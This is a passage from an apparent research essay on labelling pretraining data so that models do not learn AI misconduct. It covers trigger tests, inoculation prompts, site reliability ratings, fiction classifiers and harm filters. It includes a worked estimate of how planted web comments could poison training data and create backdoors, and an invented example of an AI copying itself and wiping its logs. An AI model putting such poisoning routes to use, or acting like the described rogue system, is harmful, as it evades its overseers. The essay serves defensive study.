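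The evidence is most useful here as a warning about tests. It gives good reason to think that a pretrained model could behave well in tests without a label and still behave badly under a related cue, but it cannot show how often this would happen after full post-training.

### What a developer would have to test

A developer would need at least two comparison models, one trained on the same documents without labels and one with the bad documents deleted. Otherwise it could not tell whether the label had contained a behaviour, created a trigger for it, or made no difference. Each model should then face the same situations under several kinds of prompt:

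- an ordinary prompt without the label;
- the label itself, to measure what the model has learned to do under it;
- descriptions, synonyms and denials of the label in ordinary words;
- the settings and formats of the labelled text, such as the opening of a thriller or an incident report, with no label;
- the good label, if the company plans to use one, combined with each of these cues.

Wording is an unreliable guide to which prompts are dangerous. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on bad advice with an inoculation prompt. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 per cent with the inoculation prompt restored. To predict which other prompts would have this effect, the researchers compared the model's internal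 state just before it answered with its average state on the bad training examples. For a prompt t, they averaged this similarity over a set of questions x:

similarity(t) = average of cos(h(x, t), μ)

where h(x, t) is the state for one question and μ is the average over the training examples. In the smaller model, this measure had a correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misbehaviour, against 0.67 for a measure of how similar the prompts were as text. When the behaviour was writing in capitals, textual similarity was no use at all.

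A developer could rank many candidate prompts this way and test the closest ones. Labels would make the search easier, because they record which documents to compare against. But Kwon and colleagues studied only two behaviours in one family of models and have not shown that the similarity causes the misbehaviour.

Rare failures also take many attempts to find. Dubiński and colleagues measured a failure rate of 0.41 per cent after 10,000 good examples. At that rate, a tester who already has the right cue needs about 730 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one failure. Tests in conversation can also miss failures that appear in other settings. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which safety training on chat removed all misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained when the model worked as an agent.

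## Whether documents can be labelled correctly

All of these tests assume that the bad documents are labelled as bad. A developer cannot read billions of pages, so the labels have to come from records of each page's origin, lists compiled by other people, or software that reads the page. Web addresses are the easiest labels to get right and help models learn the most, but they are only a rough guide to whether a passage is true, invented or harmful. Labels for those properties also exist but are considerably less accurate.

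### Which labels help a model learn

MeCo used only web domains as labels. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared three kinds of label by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The labels were the full web address, a classifier's score for educational value, and a topic paired with a format, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article". There were 24 topics and 24 formats, which made 576 possible combinations.

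Only the addresses sped up training. A model given them needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score on nine tests that the ordinary model reached after 100 billion, but only when each test prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the two models scored 46.9 and 46.7. Quality scores and topic or format labels gave no clear benefit, and a model given both the address and the quality score did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

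The quality labels had little chance to help, because the collection already excluded every page that scored below 3 out of 5. The labels could only separate decent pages from better ones.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tried more detailed labels on the same collection in a follow-up that November, *Beyond URLs*. They kept a decimal place in the quality score and had a language model describe each page's topic and format in free text. They also tried putting labels after the text, where the model being trained learns to predict them. The table shows average scores on the nine tests.

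| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | – |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, with a decimal place | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five symbols with no meaning | 47.1 | – |

Detailed labels helped when they came before the text and coarse ones did not, so quality scores probably failed earlier partly because they divided the pages too coarsely. But the differences in score are small, and the better scores are averages of three training runs, while the ordinary model's score seems to come from one.

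These results should be interpreted cautiously, because meaningless symbols produced nearly half the gain of a full address. The same five symbols stood before every document, so they contained no information about it. The model's attention to them varied with the page's quality, and it may have used them to keep track of its own estimate of that quality. A web address can also describe a page's content as well as its source. The domain alone scored 47.2, and the rest of the address, which often summarises the page, scored 46.9.

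### Why a label can steer a model without speeding up training

A label that does nothing for training speed may still control behaviour. Suppose an ideal model predicts a document x with and without its label c. The label's average saving, in bits per document, is

average of [log₂ p(x | c) − log₂ p(x)] ≤ H(c)

where H(c) is the label's entropy, the average number of bits it takes to record the label. With 576 equally common combinations, H(c) is log₂ 576, or about 9.2 bits. A model that needs 3 bits per token spends 3,000 bits on a page of 1,000 tokens, so the label can reduce its error by at most 0.3 per cent. A yes-or-no harm tag on the same page saves at most one bit.

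The saving is small because a model can usually infer a page's topic from the first few sentences. When it writes from a short prompt, it doesn't have those sentences, and the label can determine what comes next. Korbak and colleagues greatly reduced toxicity using good and bad tokens that carried at most one bit of information per sentence.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* includes a direct test of steering. For each possible next token w, the researchers took the model's raw score without a label, s₀(w), and with one, s_c(w), and exaggerated the difference:

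score(w) = s₀(w) + γ × (s_c(w) − s₀(w))

Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary generation with a label. With γ at 1.5, topic and format labels raised another model's ratings of health passages from 8.0 to 9.1 out of 10, and of history passages from 5.4 to 7.2. Addresses raised the ratings less. The labels that had not sped up training were therefore the best at steering, though the test used only 50 prompts on each subject.

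Steering did not make the text true. Given a fashion-blog label, with γ set to 2, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup". To find out whether a label prevents deceit, a developer would have to count deceitful answers to the same prompts with and without it, because neither training speed nor a fluent change of subject would show this.

### Rating sites for reliability

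The simplest way to label a page's reliability is to look up its site on a list. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) merged two public lists of questionable sites into one of 2,672 web domains. Half of them are labelled "mixed", meaning they publish some factual reporting alongside misleading material, and only eight are labelled "reliable". If a site is not on the list, its reliability is unknown.

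CRED-1 leaves out most web domains. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) counted about 14.7 million domains in a sample of 200 billion tokens, so CRED-1 could cover at most one in 5,500 of them. NewsGuard, a company that scores sites from 0 to 100, rates more than 10,000 domains, according to *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression* (2025). That is still fewer than one in 1,000, although the rated sites probably publish far more than the average site.

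The ratings also involve debatable choices. CRED-1 uses the harsher assessment when its two sources disagree about a site. It gives satire a base score of 0.3, between "unreliable" at 0.2 and "mixed" at 0.5, although satirists don't expect readers to believe their stories. Older sites score slightly higher, even though Loth and colleagues found that the sites on their list were typically 14 years old. Most of the listed sites are in English, and the ratings date from February 2026.

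Language models could rate the remaining sites, but not very well. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) cites an audit of nine models that rated sites by name. The models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another but only at about 0.50 with experts' ratings. The models seem to share many of their mistakes, so taking a vote among them would not help much.

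Eldifrawi and colleagues instead had a model check a site's articles without giving it the site's name. Giving more weight to recent articles raised the accuracy of its factuality ratings from 90 to 95 per cent on 300 sites. This weighting suits a reader who wants to know whether to trust a site today, but a training set contains pages from many years, and a page from 2016 should be labelled with the rating its site deserved in 2016.

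Even a perfect site rating would miss a good deal. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, ran ten classifiers on 3 million pages from about 530,000 sites and calculated

variation between sites / (variation between sites + variation within sites)

The result was between 0.43 and 0.62, depending on the classifier, so roughly half of the differences in score were between pages on the same site. The scores mostly estimate how useful a page is for training, so the figure for truthfulness could be different. The scores can also be badly skewed, as with one classifier that gave English sites a median of 0.0005 and other sites 0.29.

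Even when each article is judged separately, a classifier can score highly without checking whether the article is true. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examined a popular collection of real and fake news on which a classifier was right 99.1 per cent of the time. The name "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21 per cent of the real articles and 0.04 per cent of the fake ones. A rule that labelled articles real only if they contained that name would be right about 99.6 per cent of the time on this collection, but would be nearly useless elsewhere.

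### Untrusted text at trusted addresses

Many pages contain text that the site's owner did not write. Users write nearly all the text on social media, so the tool in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) checks the BBC's account on X rather than rating X as a whole. Newspapers and blogs have the same problem with their comment sections.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages, and ran these through the usual software. The planted text survived extraction from the page 71.9 per cent of the time, and 5.5 per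 cent of what was left passed the filters for language and quality:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who tried every page could therefore reach about 0.13 per cent of documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of a large open training set. At that rate, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to insert 250 poisoned documents, the number that produced a backdoor in earlier research. Software that posts comments automatically could try that many pages.

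Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over its rival, such as Airbus over Boeing. The models learned the same preference. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of it in the larger models, leaving less than 15 per cent of the effect in one with 709 million parameters.

Giving a whole site one label could make a comment planted on a newspaper's page more harmful, because the comment would inherit the newspaper's good rating. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models rely more on text under a tag with a good record. Graf and colleagues located comment sections by looking for traces of commenting software in the page's code. Developers could use the same traces to label comments separately, with fairly little effort, before discarding the code.

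### Where fiction begins

A fiction label needs a boundary between invented and factual text, and many documents lie on both sides of it.

| Text | What is invented | What the author asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Satirical news report | The events | A real opinion of the people it mocks |
| Alternate history | Everything after the turning point | Often, the real events before it |
| Fan fiction | The new plot | Nothing, though it may describe the original characters accurately |
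| Role-play on a forum | Posts written in character | The players' remarks to each other |
| Film review | The plot that it retells | The verdict, the cast and the release date |
| Safety paper with a scenario | The scenario | The argument that the scenario illustrates |

A film review, like the safety paper, is non-fiction, but it might describe a machine deceiving its operators in as much detail as a novel does.

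Existing genre labels were not designed for these distinctions. Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 formats, one of which, "Creative Writing", covers stories, novel chapters, poems and song lyrics. It accounts for 1.9 per cent of their text. They have no category for satire, alternate history or role-play. By their definitions, role-play on a forum would probably count as a comment section, and film transcripts share a category with transcripts of court hearings.

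Their classifier has 140 million parameters and imitates the choices of a much larger language model. It gave pages the same format label as the larger model 91.8 per cent of the time on average, and 80.5 per cent for the worst category. These figures exclude about a fifth of the pages, on which the larger model's confidence was below 75 per cent. Awkward cases such as satire are probably common among them. The figures also measure agreement with the larger model, whose labels may be wrong.

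Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, measured more directly how well a classifier detects fiction, using people's conversations with ChatGPT. When the classifier marked a conversation as fiction, it was right 97 per cent of the time, and it found 94 per cent of the fiction. Human annotators agreed with one another less about fan fiction (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about fiction in general (0.90).

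That accuracy would not carry over to the web, where fiction is much rarer. More than a third of the conversations involved fiction. If the share in the test was exactly a third, the classifier wrongly marked about 1.5 per cent of the other conversations as fiction. At the same error rates, in a set of 10,000 web pages that included 190 pages of fiction, it would find 179 of the 190 and wrongly mark about 143 other pages, so 44 per cent of the pages labelled as fiction would not be fiction. Web pages might also be harder to classify than conversations, since a person asking a chatbot for a story usually says so.

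### What harm filters disagree about

Harm is the property developers have the most experience labelling, because they have used automatic filters for harmful text for years. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four such filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers. The test sentences came from Common Crawl and mentioned people's gender or origin.

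They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two of the guardrails agreed with each other at 0.60, but the third agreed with them at only 0.34 and 0.30. Three of the four filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. The differences partly reflect what each system's makers regard as harmful. One guardrail mostly flagged breaches of copyright and privacy, which none of the filters checks for. The meaning of a harm label therefore depends largely on which system assigns it.

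Some errors affected particular groups more than others. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a widely used list of sexual words flagged 48.5 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people and 76.8 per cent of those mentioning transgender people. All three guardrails also flagged a larger share of the sentences mentioning transgender people, while a list of slurs flagged a larger share of those mentioning cisgender people. For sentences about Central Americans, the list of sexual words flagged 99.3 per cent and a filter trained on abusive Reddit posts flagged 0.4 per cent.

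If such a filter decided which documents got the bad token, the model would learn that the token partly means "mentions transgender people". If the operator always ran the model with the good token, it would probably write about transgender people less often, and the operator might never notice.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged, including a piece of music history about a Black woman who sang frankly about sex in the early 1970s. That figure is not an error rate for harm labels, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and they asked whether to remove a text. A person might want to keep a sentence and still mark it as offensive. The students gave the same answer 85 per cent of the time, but since most answers were "keep", chance alone would have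 produced about 72 per cent agreement. Their kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.46.

Filters can also miss text written to get past them. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) found that harmful training data could pass safety screening, mostly as fiction and role-play.

### Labels for a site, a page and a sentence

Consider an invented page on the site of a respected newspaper. It reviews a thriller called *Second Server* and has one reader's comment underneath.

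| Sentence | Site label | Page label | Sentence label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "*Second Server* opens on Friday." | Reliable | Reliable, non-fiction | Reliable, non-fiction |
| "At 02:14 the system copies itself and wipes the log." | Reliable | Reliable, non-fiction | Fiction, AI misconduct |
| "The director spent a month in a real data centre." | Reliable | Reliable, non-fiction | Reliable, non-fiction |
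| Comment: "My bank's AI did the same last year." | Reliable | Reliable, non-fiction | Unverified, AI misconduct |

The site and page labels describe the review reasonably well, but they classify the film's plot and a stranger's claim as reliable non-fiction. Those are the two sentences a developer worried about rogue AI would most want to mark. Labelling every sentence solves this if the labeller labels them correctly.

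A labeller can often recognise toxicity from a single sentence, as in Korbak and colleagues' experiment, but recognising fiction often takes more context. The labeller has to read the rest of the review to know that the line about 02:14 describes a film. Labelling each sentence also creates many more chances for error. If the labeller mislabels 5 per cent of sentences independently, a page of 40 sentences will contain two errors on average, and only about 13 per cent of such pages will have none.

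Labelling by section would be a sensible compromise. A web page's code shows where the comments begin, so labelling them would take almost no work. A language model could label longer passages, such as a plot summary or a scenario in a safety paper, using the rest of the page as context. A sentence of commentary could also explain that a reviewer is retelling a film.

### What labelling would cost

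TurnTrout's post on self-fulfilling misalignment estimates the price of having a language model label 15 trillion tokens. It assumes February 2025 prices of $0.075 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written, with one label for every 100 tokens. The post puts the total at $117,000, but its own figures give ten times as much:

- reading: 15,000,000 million tokens × $0.075 = $1,125,000
- writing: 150,000 million tokens × $0.30 = $45,000
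- total: $1,170,000

The corrected sum is still small beside the cost of training a leading model, so the mistake does not undermine Turner's case. But the estimate leaves out the instructions the labeller must read with each page. If they are as long as the page, the reading cost doubles. Newer models can also cost more. The same job would cost just under $4 million with a newer small model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at the rates listed by the consultancy IntuitionLabs ($0.25 and $1.50).

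A small classifier is far cheaper. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of English and French language models, used one to grade 6.5 billion documents as low, medium or high quality, with factual accuracy among the criteria. This took about 2,800 hours of graphics-chip time, which would cost less than $10,000 at $3 an hour. But the classifier read at most 512 tokens of each document, so it would miss a planted comment under a long article or a twist at the end of a story. *Gaperon* also tried using it to predict each document's subject area, but found the results unsatisfactory.

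People would still have to check the labels, and the errors that matter most, bad documents labelled good, are the hardest to find. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 5 per cent of documents are bad and the labeller marks a tenth of those as good. Then only about one in 190 documents labelled good is bad. To find 100 of these mistakes, enough to see what kinds of story the labeller tends to miss, people would have to read around 19,000 documents. At three minutes each, that would take about 950 hours.
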